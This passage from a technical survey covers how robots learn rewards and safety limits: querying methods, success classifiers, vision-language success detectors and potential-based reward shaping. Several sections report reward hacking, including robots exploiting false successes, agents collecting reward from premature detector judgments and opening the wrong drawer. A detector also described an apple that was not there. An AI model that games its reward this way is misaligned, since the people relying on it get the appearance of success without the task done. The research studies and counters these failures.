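Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits counting less, and r(s, a) is the reward. Further equations keep x consistent with how the building works. The condition x = 0 is a hard constraint, so it rules out visits to forbidden states however large the reward.

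Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious. The first algorithm, DomPolicies, finds the ones that could matter:

1. It treats all unknown features as free and finds the best plan. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves the first box and opens the second door, so they matter too.
3. It goes on locking combinations of the features found so far, and adds any others that the new plans change.
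4. It stops when it has covered every combination and no new feature turns up.

This leaves the carpet, two boxes and a door. A third box and a third door are never part of a best plan, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The program also skips any combination that an earlier plan already settles, which in this example is 11 of the 16.

The robot may then ask one question about k of these features. It chooses by *minimax regret*:

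worst regret of q = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The value u(q, c) is what the robot achieves if it asks about the features in q and the person would actually allow changes to the features in c. The maximum is over all alternative questions q′ and all possible sets c, and the robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

For example, suppose the known safe route takes 20 steps, a route over the carpet takes 10, and a route that only requires moving a box takes 13. The robot may ask about one thing. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the box can be moved. The robot then walks 20 steps when asking about the box would have led to 13, a regret of 7. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box can't be moved but the carpet is allowed, a regret of 10. It therefore asks about the carpet, even if the person almost certainly wants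 the carpet kept clean, because minimax regret ignores probabilities.

Checking every set of k features is slow, so the second algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one set and finds the plan that produces its worst regret. It adds the features this plan changes to a pool, then repeats the step for other sets from the pool, skipping any it can prove are no better than a set already checked. Zhang and colleagues proved that once the pool stops growing, the best question from the pool is the best overall.

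In 1,500 simulated offices with 10 randomly placed carpets each, MMRQ-k found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and, as k grew, needed much less computation than that search. A greedy method often did just as well when k was small, and almost any question was good when k approached the number of carpets. MMRQ-k had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about 4 carpets and all 10 were relevant. No people took part, and the robot knew in advance exactly what each action would change. The robot also assumed that an answer about one carpet carries no information about another, which seems unlikely in a real office.

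The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. If the robot has no safe plan, it can use the method from *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) and ask about one feature at a time until it finds one or proves that none exists. Suppose two routes both require opening the same door, and that one also crosses a carpet while the other moves a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that starts with the door needs 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

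The rule for finding such questions adds two kinds of expected progress. A "yes" counts for more if it removes more of the obstacles that block every route, and a "no" counts for more if it rules out more routes. The door scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.5 each. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, this rule and a more elaborate version needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, that strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

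### Evidence from a tidy room

Shah and colleagues' robot asks nothing. If people have lived in a room for a while and the vase is still whole, they have probably been careful with it. The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every history that could have led to the room as it is now:

P(room | w) = Σ P(history | w)

Here w is a set of feature weights, and P(history | w) assumes that Alice usually chose actions with a higher expected reward under those weights. If Alice didn't mind broken vases, many histories would have ended with a broken vase, so an intact one is evidence of a negative weight on breakage. The program searches for the weights that make the present room most likely and adds them to the reward Alice stated.

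Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties and with following the stated reward alone. The first penalty is for any difference from the features of the starting state. The second, *relative reachability*, is for actions that put other states out of reach, such as breaking a vase. The table shows which methods behaved as intended in small grid worlds.

| Situation | Stated reward only | Penalty for differences | Relative reachability | Inferred from the room |
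|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that must not break | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, but no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery, but no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for differences broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, although Alice wanted the train to run.

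In the last row, the robot broke the second vase. Alice had never walked near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered histories in which she passed the vase, and it went around. Zhang and colleagues' robot would have treated the vase as locked from the beginning, and would have had to take a detour or ask a question. Both methods still need a feature for broken vases.

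Some inferred preferences were also wrong or ambiguous. The robot gave carpets a small positive weight because Alice's likely routes crossed them, and because one battery was gone, it concluded that she disliked batteries. Inferred preferences tend to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with almost any task. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might ask Alice about such conflicts.

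Earlier work assumed a known model of the environment and hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces much of this with learned models that simulate backwards from the observed state. The method recovered fairly good behaviour for simulated robots from a few states, and sometimes just one. The paper concludes, however, that observed states can't completely replace other information about the reward.

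### Learning limits from comparisons

People can also teach a cost function by comparing trajectories for safety and labelling each one safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model has a weakness here because it learns mainly which trajectory is worse, while a constraint depends on how bad trajectories are on average.

Suppose nine trips out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 30, because one collision led to several more. The average cost is 3, which exceeds a limit of 2. A model that assigns the tenth trip a cost of 10 still ranks all ten correctly and labels the tenth unsafe, but its estimated average is 1, so the policy passes.

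Their remedy is a *dead zone*. With the safety threshold set to zero, ordinary training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe trajectory above zero, and the new loss pushes it above a margin δ:

loss for an unsafe trajectory = −log σ(estimated cost − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Li and colleagues proved that the modified loss gives unsafe trajectories higher estimated costs than the ordinary loss does after the same training. The proof doesn't show that the new costs are correct, and too large a δ would make the agent needlessly cautious. In their benchmark tests, the full method did better than earlier methods on both safety and reward.

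*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that these methods need separate information about the task and safety. A person who prefers one drive to another may be weighing comfort, speed and danger together, as in the coffee example.

### Limits in plain words

A person can state a limit in a sentence, separately from the task. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn instructions to a wheeled robot into a record of the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a speed limit that applies around the sofa. Cameras locate the object, and a *safety filter* checks each planned movement by simulating what could follow. If the movement would leave too little margin, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

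GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. In 25 simulated trips with rules such as "avoid going beneath the table", the robot never broke the rule and reached its goal 92 per cent of the time. With vaguer warnings such as "be extra careful near stairs", it again broke no rule but got stuck in 4 trips out of 10, either because the cameras had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planned route.

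Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single neural network to act as the filter for many instructions. It estimates the smallest safety margin if the robot takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. A robot arm had to move a block while avoiding objects named in a sentence. Using camera images, the filter cut collisions from 76 to 46 per cent of attempts, but successful deliveries fell from 100 to 40 per cent. Collisions stayed at 46 per cent even when the filter received the exact positions of all objects, so poor vision can't fully explain the remaining collisions.

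The filter did respond to the wording. When the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it 26 per cent of the time if the sentence named it as an obstacle, and 74 per cent if the sentence named another object. With objects that were new to the filter, the rates were closer, at 52 and 60 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could supply the safety labels. The most accurate model overall recognised only 56.4 per cent of violations, so the researchers used measured distances for training instead.

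### Choosing between a limit, a price and a question

A hard constraint suits harm that saving time could never justify, such as spilling coffee into a laptop or hitting a person. The robot must be able to measure the relevant feature reliably, and at least one route must satisfy the constraint. When a network has to learn the limit, as in Tabbara and colleagues' tests, the constraint is not truly hard, and the designer should expect violations.

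A penalty is better than a strict ban for things that people are willing to trade off. Most people would accept a slightly dirty carpet to save ten minutes but not ten seconds, and a ban would make the robot take absurd detours. Comparisons between routes of different lengths are a natural way to set the size of the penalty.

The robot should ask a question when the answer could improve its plan enough to justify the interruption. In the laptop example, permission to take the short route would save 4 steps. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that the person would allow it, perhaps because the laptop is old, asking saves 2 steps on average. That hardly justifies disturbing anyone for a single trip, but over a hundred trips it comes to 200 steps. If a chair blocks the way round, the robot can deliver the coffee only if the person allows the short route.

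In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the robot also chooses when to ask for feedback and in what form, from simple approval of an action to a full correction. It weighs how much it would learn from each answer against the effort required of the person, so it requests detailed help only in the few situations that need it, such as a narrow passage between two vases.

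## How do examples of a goal state become a reward?

The constraints in the coffee example keep the cup away from the laptop, but the robot also needs a reward for putting the cup on the coaster. To show this goal, a person can place the cup there by hand and take photographs of the finished scene, without knowing how the robot arm could do it. The training program then has to use these photographs to compute a reward for every state the robot visits.

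### Why a fixed classifier rewards the wrong states

The simplest method uses a *success classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a finished task. Someone collects pictures of successes and failures and trains the network to tell them apart. The agent then practises with the network's output as its reward.

Suppose an untrained agent visits 10,000 states and the task is complete in 10 of them. A classifier that identifies every success but misclassifies 1 per cent of the other states will reward the 10 true successes and about 100 false ones. About 91 per cent of the rewarded states are then false successes, even though the classifier labels about 99 per cent of all states correctly.

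Training makes this worse, because the algorithm makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent, including behaviour rewarded by mistake. False successes may also be easier to reach than true ones. For example, the robot might hold the cup in front of the camera so that it appears to stand on the coaster. As the agent changes its behaviour, it reaches states unlike the training pictures, where the error rate may be much higher than 1 per cent.

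Fu, Singh and colleagues observed this in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a point 3 metres away. They trained a classifier to separate 500 success states from states visited by a robot acting at random. Robots trained with the classifier's output as their reward finished between 2.7 and 3.9 metres from the goal on average, depending on the version of the task, so they made little progress or none.

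### Treating the agent's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues' remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier. After each round of practice, the program trains it to separate the person's success examples from the states the agent has just visited, which count as failures. The agent then practises with the new classifier. If the agent has found a false success, pictures of it soon fill the set of failures, and the reward for it drops.

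The best possible output of such a classifier follows from its loss. Let g(s) be the density of state s among the goal examples, meaning how common it is there, and let q(s) be its density among the states the agent visits. If the program uses equal numbers of both, state s contributes this much to the loss:

−g(s) × log D(s) − q(s) × log(1 − D(s))

D(s) is the classifier's output. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means g(s) / D(s) = q(s) / (1 − D(s)), and therefore

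D(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + q(s))

The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log(g / q). With some invented densities, the formulas give these values:

| State | g | q | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the coaster, early in training | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Cup on the coaster, as often as in the examples | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cup on the coaster, more often than in the examples | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −1.1 |
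| False success, absent from the examples | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −∞ |

When the agent's states match the examples, the classifier outputs one half for a true goal state because it can no longer distinguish the agent's successes from the person's. Its output therefore isn't the probability that the task is complete. The reward also discourages the agent from returning to one kind of success far more often than it appears in the examples.

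VICE uses a slightly different form, D = p / (p + π), where π is the probability the policy assigns to its action. Since π is already available, the network has to learn only p. In theory, p then reflects how likely the state is to count as a success, regardless of which actions the agent tends to take.

The table shows how far from the goal the agents finished, averaged over five runs. The last column is for agents that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

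| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than training on the true reward in the last two tasks, probably because its reward rises as the agent approaches the goal. An agent with a yes-or-no reward learns nothing until it reaches the goal region by chance.

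Examples of a goal also don't specify when the goal should hold. VICE can require success at every step or at least once. When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, the block's average distance from the target was about the same under both options (0.59 and 0.61), but its closest distance was smaller when one moment of success was enough (0.25 instead of 0.36). Requiring success at every step better suits a task like placing a cup of coffee on a coaster, where the cup should stay.

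### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Few people will take 10,000 photographs of a finished task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number to 80 by letting the robot ask questions. At fixed intervals, the robot picks the state with the highest success score since its last question, shows a person the picture and asks whether the task is complete. If the person says yes, the robot adds the picture to the goal examples. If the person says no, nothing needs to change, because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure.

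Singh and colleagues found that asking a person about the states where the classifier is least certain, a common rule for choosing such questions, worked poorly. An agent exploits states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Only states with high scores can be errors of this kind, so a person needs to check those.

They tested the method, VICE-RAQ, on a real robot arm that saw only camera pictures. Each success rate comes from 10 trials:

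| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Putting a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal images | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Practice time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person labelled at most 0.4 per cent of the states the robot visited. Singh and colleagues ran each method five times in simulation. The two partial methods succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so luck may explain why one did better at pushing and the other at shelving. The combined method was much more consistent.

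The shelf had more than one free slot, and the goal images showed books in different ones. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. A robot that had to reproduce a single goal image would have used the slot in that image even when another was closer.

### Learning whether an action leads to success later

A success classifier scores the present state, so a second algorithm has to learn which actions lead to high scores. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines the two steps in a method called *recursive classification of examples*. The method trains a network C(s, a) to estimate whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later, without a separate reward model.

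The estimate is in the form of odds. C / (1 − C) is the probability of future success, with later successes counting less. A discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how quickly their value falls. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program takes some success examples s\*, picks the actions a\* that the current policy would choose there, and trains C towards 1 for these pairs.
2. It takes recorded steps in which action a led from state s to state s′, and picks the policy's next action, a′. It calculates the odds for that next step, w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)), and trains C(s, a) towards γw / (1 + γw).
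3. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a high C.

The first two steps together minimise this loss:

loss = (1 − γ) × CE(C(s\*, a\*), 1) + (1 + γw) × CE(C(s, a), γw / (1 + γw))

CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises the network for being far from its target. The target in the second term has odds of γw. If γ is 0.9 and the next step has odds of 0.5, the target is 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.31, or odds of 0.45. Information about success therefore travels backwards one step at a time, with the odds shrinking by a tenth at each step.

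The same rule lowers the odds of states that the network wrongly treats as successes. Suppose the network gives such a state odds of 0.5 and the agent stays there. The next state is the same one, so the target odds fall to 0.45, then 0.405, and so on towards zero. At a true goal, the first term of the loss keeps the odds up.

Success examples alone don't show how reliably a state solves the task. Suppose a person places a cup on the left or right coaster many times, not always successfully, and supplies photographs of only the successes, 80 on the left and 20 on the right. If they tried both sides equally often, the left is more reliable, but if they tried the left 800 times and the right 20 times, the left worked only one time in ten and the right worked every time.

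Eysenbach and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the person visited each state as often as the agent did. They note that earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it. The assumption can fail when people and robots have different abilities. For example, a person may usually put things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly reaches the lowest one. The robot would then rate the higher shelf as more satisfactory. A cautious alternative is to assume the worst about how the person collected the examples, which favours a policy that reaches many of the examples, not just the easiest.

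With 200 success examples per task, the method did better than VICE and five other methods on seven simulated tasks. It learned to pick an object out of a bin and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which none of the others made any progress. With camera images as input, it also learned to reach for objects of sizes that did not appear in the examples. But it did poorly on harder image-based tasks, and its estimates of the chance of success were poorly calibrated, so an estimate of 0.3 doesn't mean that the agent will succeed 30 per cent of the time.

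### Judging a state against an instruction

These methods train a new classifier for each task. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, instead trained one network, D(c, s), to predict whether state s satisfies instruction c. Their method, AGILE, trains an agent to move blocks around a small grid, following instructions such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". At each step, the agent receives one point if D is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. D's positive training examples are instructions paired with goal states, and the negative ones are instructions paired with states the agent reached while following them.

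As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but the program still labels them as failures. By VICE's ratio, D falls to one half when the agent reaches the goal as often as the examples do, and AGILE stops giving reward at that point. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by D, discard the top 75 per cent as possible successes, and use only the rest as failures. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

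The discarded states include the false successes from which the classifier could learn most. Singh and colleagues' robot would ask a person about these discarded states, because a person can tell which are real successes, while AGILE can only estimate this from the score.

In the first set of tasks, the agent had to create spatial relations, such as a red circle directly above a blue square. It succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the best agent trained on the true reward, and did equally well on instructions held back from training. But it needed more than 100,000 example goal states for its best results, and with 8,000 it reached only 60 per cent.

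False positives do lasting harm mainly when nothing corrects them. The classifier's false-positive rate was between 20 and 50 per cent early in training, but the agent still learned faster than one trained on the true reward with the same basic algorithm. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that generous early rewards may have helped, because the rewards became stricter as the agent improved.

The second set had 36 instructions for building shapes from blocks, with about 390 million correct end states. The researchers wrote no reward function and judged 200 attempts by eye. The best of ten agents built the right shape in 58 per cent of them. Its success rate fell from 92 per cent with four blocks on the grid to 24 per cent with eight, because the extra blocks got in its way.

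A separate model of the goal can also be reused when the environment changes. When the researchers made red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 per cent. The instructions still meant the same thing, so the unchanged classifier could still provide the reward, and further training with it raised success to 69 per cent.

### How accurate are current success detectors?

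A program can often check the end state of a software task directly, but for a robot, a model usually has to judge the end state from camera images. By 2026, many researchers used vision-language models for this. These models receive the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and can judge tasks for which nobody has collected goal images.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77 per cent. Detectors did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts are in contact, none exceeded 60 per cent.

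Five of the detectors were general models given extra training to spot robot failures. All five scored lower than the models they started from, two of them by less than half a percentage point. Their published scores had looked better partly because of the test data. One was 80.6 per cent accurate on a test set in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have been almost as accurate.

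Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning from Gemma 4, the second-best detector, and found that the model tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model's answer describes an apple inside it. Cropping the images to the area that shows whether the task succeeded raised the best detector's score by about 2 points.

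Detecting some failures may require other sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines failed attempts in simulation that were wrongly recorded as successes. Data from the robot's joints revealed almost all of these failures when the task was to transfer an object, but only some when the task was to insert one. Detecting insertion failures reliably required vision. These errors matter even without reinforcement learning, because a robot that learns by imitation will copy the failed attempts as if they had succeeded.

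Newer detectors are much better on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector on 52,598 recorded attempts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on new recordings of a robot model from its training data. On robots and laboratories absent from the robot-specific training, it reached 78.2 per cent, slightly below the 79.4 per cent of the model it started from. Its probabilities were also less reliable there, with an average calibration error of 15 percentage points, up from 3. The person who labelled a further 200 videos could not clearly tell success from failure in 65 of them.

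Chen did not use the detector as a training reward, but the earlier calculation illustrates how often it might reward failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector is equally good at recognising successes and failures. At 95.2 per cent accuracy, it would accept about 48 successes and 46 failures. At 78.2 per cent, it would accept about 39 successes and 207 failures, so 84 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

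### Reward hacking with fixed detectors

Most of these detectors stay fixed while the agent learns, which brings back the problem that VICE was meant to solve. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut. A vision-language model often reported success too early, and the agent collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements and using a model's score as the only reward. The robots succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks when GPT-5 gave the score, and on 5 when Gemini did. The failures were mainly reward hacking. With SOLE-R1, a model the researchers trained to score partial progress, the robots reached that success rate on 24 tasks. When they failed, it was more often because the scores were too flat or noisy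 to learn from. SOLE-R1's training videos included clumsy and reversed attempts, and a version trained without realistic failures was much easier to exploit.

Reward hacking is harder to notice when true success rises as well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the success score of a model called Robometer as the reward. They compared this with training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete:

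| Reward | Success | Failures that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer could barely tell a success from an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, even though the success rate and its overall accuracy both looked good. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time, but most failures were easy to recognise because they barely moved anything. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 per cent, close to chance. On the same measure, *TOPReward* (2026) reports 96.5 per cent for a vision-language model without any reward training, but this doesn't show how the model would score the particular mistakes an agent might learn.

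Luo and colleagues' explanation is that light training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though successes scored slightly higher.

The rule can also predict hacking before training starts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy, and it chose between the cubes by their position. The researchers predicted that, in one of three arrangements, Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. Such a prediction takes between 120 and 512 labelled attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in one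 training run. The simulator can supply the labels, and for a real robot a person can label videos of the attempts.

The problem carried over to a real robot. Before the extra training in simulation on Robometer's score, the robot opened the wrong drawer without completing the task in 8.3 per cent of attempts. Afterwards, it did so in 24.2 per cent.

Luo and colleagues' repair works during training in a simulator. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the pictures again, and Robometer scores the new pictures. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. On the real robot, this reduced wrong-drawer failures to 10.8 per cent without lowering the success rate. However, it also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase on the way to the drawer, the vase is upright again in the pictures that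 determine the reward. The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

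## How can an agent be rewarded for getting closer to a goal, and which parts of the goal count?

Even a perfect success classifier gives an agent no reward until it reaches the goal. Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row and picks each one at random from four options. It will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Every other attempt gets zero reward, whether it went wrong at the first move or the last. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. A *dense* reward also gives credit for partial progress, so it needs some measure of how near each state is to the goal.

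A careless dense reward can change what the agent learns. If the robot earns points whenever the cup gets closer to the coaster and loses none when it moves away, it can collect points forever by moving the cup back and forth. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found that several well-known faults in extra rewards arise because the rewards lack a particular mathematical form.

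### Potential-based shaping

In that form, a function Φ, called the *potential*, scores how close each state is to the goal. At every step, the program adds this to the task's own reward:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

As before, γ is the discount factor, so a reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

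Σ γᵗ × [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the program sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total added reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This shifts every policy's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

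For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.8 beside the coaster. Placing the cup earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt.

| Route | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted shaping total | Discounted task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.25, 0.22, −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.81 |
| Turns back once | 0.25, −0.32, 0.25, 0.22, −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.66 |

The robot gets a positive reward for its first step in the right direction, but it gains nothing overall by turning back and repeating that step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the zero potential at the end matters because a finished attempt has no next step in which to subtract the last potential.

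The γ in the formula matters too. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that if a program rewards the plain difference, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), the discounted total is −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), which rewards the agent for every step it spends in a state with a high potential. Suppose the robot is holding the cup beside the coaster, where the potential is 0.8, and an attempt to put it down succeeds 30 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a spill with a potential of zero. With the plain difference and a potential of 1 for success, trying is worth 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits forever. With potential-based shaping, trying is worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, but waiting loses 0.08 per step, or 0.8 in total, so trying is better by 0.3, the same margin as without shaping. When Tan and colleagues removed the potential-based form,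 the average success rate on three real robot tasks fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent, because the robot stopped at states that were merely good enough.

Ng and colleagues' result holds for any potential, including a bad one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the result still holds if the potential changes during training, so a program can keep improving it. Without further assumptions about the task, no other reward for moving between states has the same guarantee.

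However, the guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Stepping into lava ends the attempt, so the lava has a potential of zero, the same as the goal. Halfway across, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while a good step earns at most 0.12. Dying and succeeding earn the same total shaping reward, so the task reward still makes success better, but an agent that has never reached the goal has never received that reward. Adding 1 to every potential except the final ones would change the shaping reward for the lava step from 0.5 to −0.5 without affecting the best policy. A designer therefore has to choose the scale of Φ carefully, even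 though the theorem allows any scale.

### Distance to a picture of the goal

If the person has supplied a photograph of the finished task, the simplest potential is the negative of the pixel difference between that photograph and the current camera image. This is a poor measure of progress because, once the cup is completely off the coaster, the difference is about the same whether the cup is 5 centimetres away or 50. The robot's arm or a change in daylight may also alter more pixels than the cup does.

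A better measure compares the pictures' *representations*, the lists of numbers that a neural network makes from them, as SIRL does with paths. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, trained such a network on videos. It learned to give similar representations to frames within 0.2 seconds of each other, and different ones to frames more than 0.4 seconds apart. If a picture shows a scene only moments away from the goal, its representation should then be close to the goal's, however many pixels differ.

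A distance of this kind is the same in both directions, but moving between two states often takes longer one way than the other. Knocking a cup off a table takes an instant, while cleaning up and putting it back takes much longer.

### Time to the goal, learned from videos of people

The second version of Alakuijala and colleagues' method avoids this symmetry by estimating time. A network d receives a frame from a video and a later frame, in that order, and learns to predict the number of frames between them:

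loss = Σ (d(sₜ, sₜ₊δ) − δ)²

Any later frame can serve as the goal, and the right answer, δ, comes from the video, so nobody has to label anything. Both versions learned from the same 220,847 clips of people handling objects, such as pushing a computer mouse from left to right. The clips averaged four seconds and showed no robots.

The researchers then used the estimates to train simulated robot arms, with a picture of the goal for each task:

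reward = −max(0, d(next state, goal) − d(goal, goal)) / T

T is a scaling factor. The robot also received 1 point for success. The distance term penalizes the robot at every step for its remaining distance, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried rewarding the reduction in distance, which is closer to potential-based shaping, but this worked worse, possibly because it was noisier. They kept the distance penalty and chose T so that the penalty at the start was about a third of a point, too small to override the reward for success.

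Adding the representation-based distance to the success reward cut the practice the robot needed by a factor of 10 for pushing a puck to its target and by a factor of more than 18 for opening a drawer. Adding pixel distance helped with pushing, though much less than either learned measure, and did not reliably teach the robot to open the drawer. The added distances could help little on three easier tasks, including closing a drawer and turning a tap, because the robot learned those quickly from the success reward alone.

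Without the success reward, the robot in the pushing task moved its arm to the position shown in the goal picture and ignored the puck. The network had learned to rely on arm position because, in videos of people, it predicts the remaining time very well. This is another case of causal confusion, and an importance mark on the puck would supply the missing information. The robot failed in a similar way at opening the drawer until the researchers added a picture of the arm at the drawer handle as an intermediate goal.

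The quality of the estimates on human videos also did not predict how well a robot would learn from those estimates. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to train a robot with the estimates to find out whether they are useful.

### Asking people which state is nearer

People can also judge progress directly. In *HuGE*, the method described by Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, a person sees two states the robot has reached and says which one is nearer the goal. A network f learns from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to estimate the distance from any state to the goal. The program uses f only to decide where the robot should explore:

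1. It picks a state the robot has already visited, with a probability proportional to exp(−α × f(state, goal)). A high α favours the states that people consider nearest, and an α of zero makes all states equally likely.
2. The robot returns to that state and acts at random from there, which usually takes it to some new states.
3. The program treats the recording as a demonstration of how to reach every state the robot reached, and trains the policy to copy it. This technique is called *hindsight relabelling*.
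4. People compare some of the new states, and the cycle repeats.

The printed training formula gives nearer states a higher f, but the formula for picking states works only if nearer states have a lower f. The steps here follow the text, which describes f as a distance.

The policy never tries to maximise f, so the robot has no learned reward to hack. If people wrongly say that a dead end is near the goal, the robot wastes time there, but it still learns a correct route to the dead end and doesn't learn a wrong route to the goal. HuGE separates guidance from the goal by keeping people's answers out of the policy's training altogether, whereas potential-based shaping does so by making the guidance cancel out.

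Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including a maze, stacking blocks and opening several doors in a kitchen. A program answered the comparisons in most of these tests. HuGE did as well as a version that always explored from the best possible state. It did better than methods that explored everything new, relied on hindsight relabelling alone, or used the comparisons to train a reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward rarely reached the goal, so it had little to learn from.

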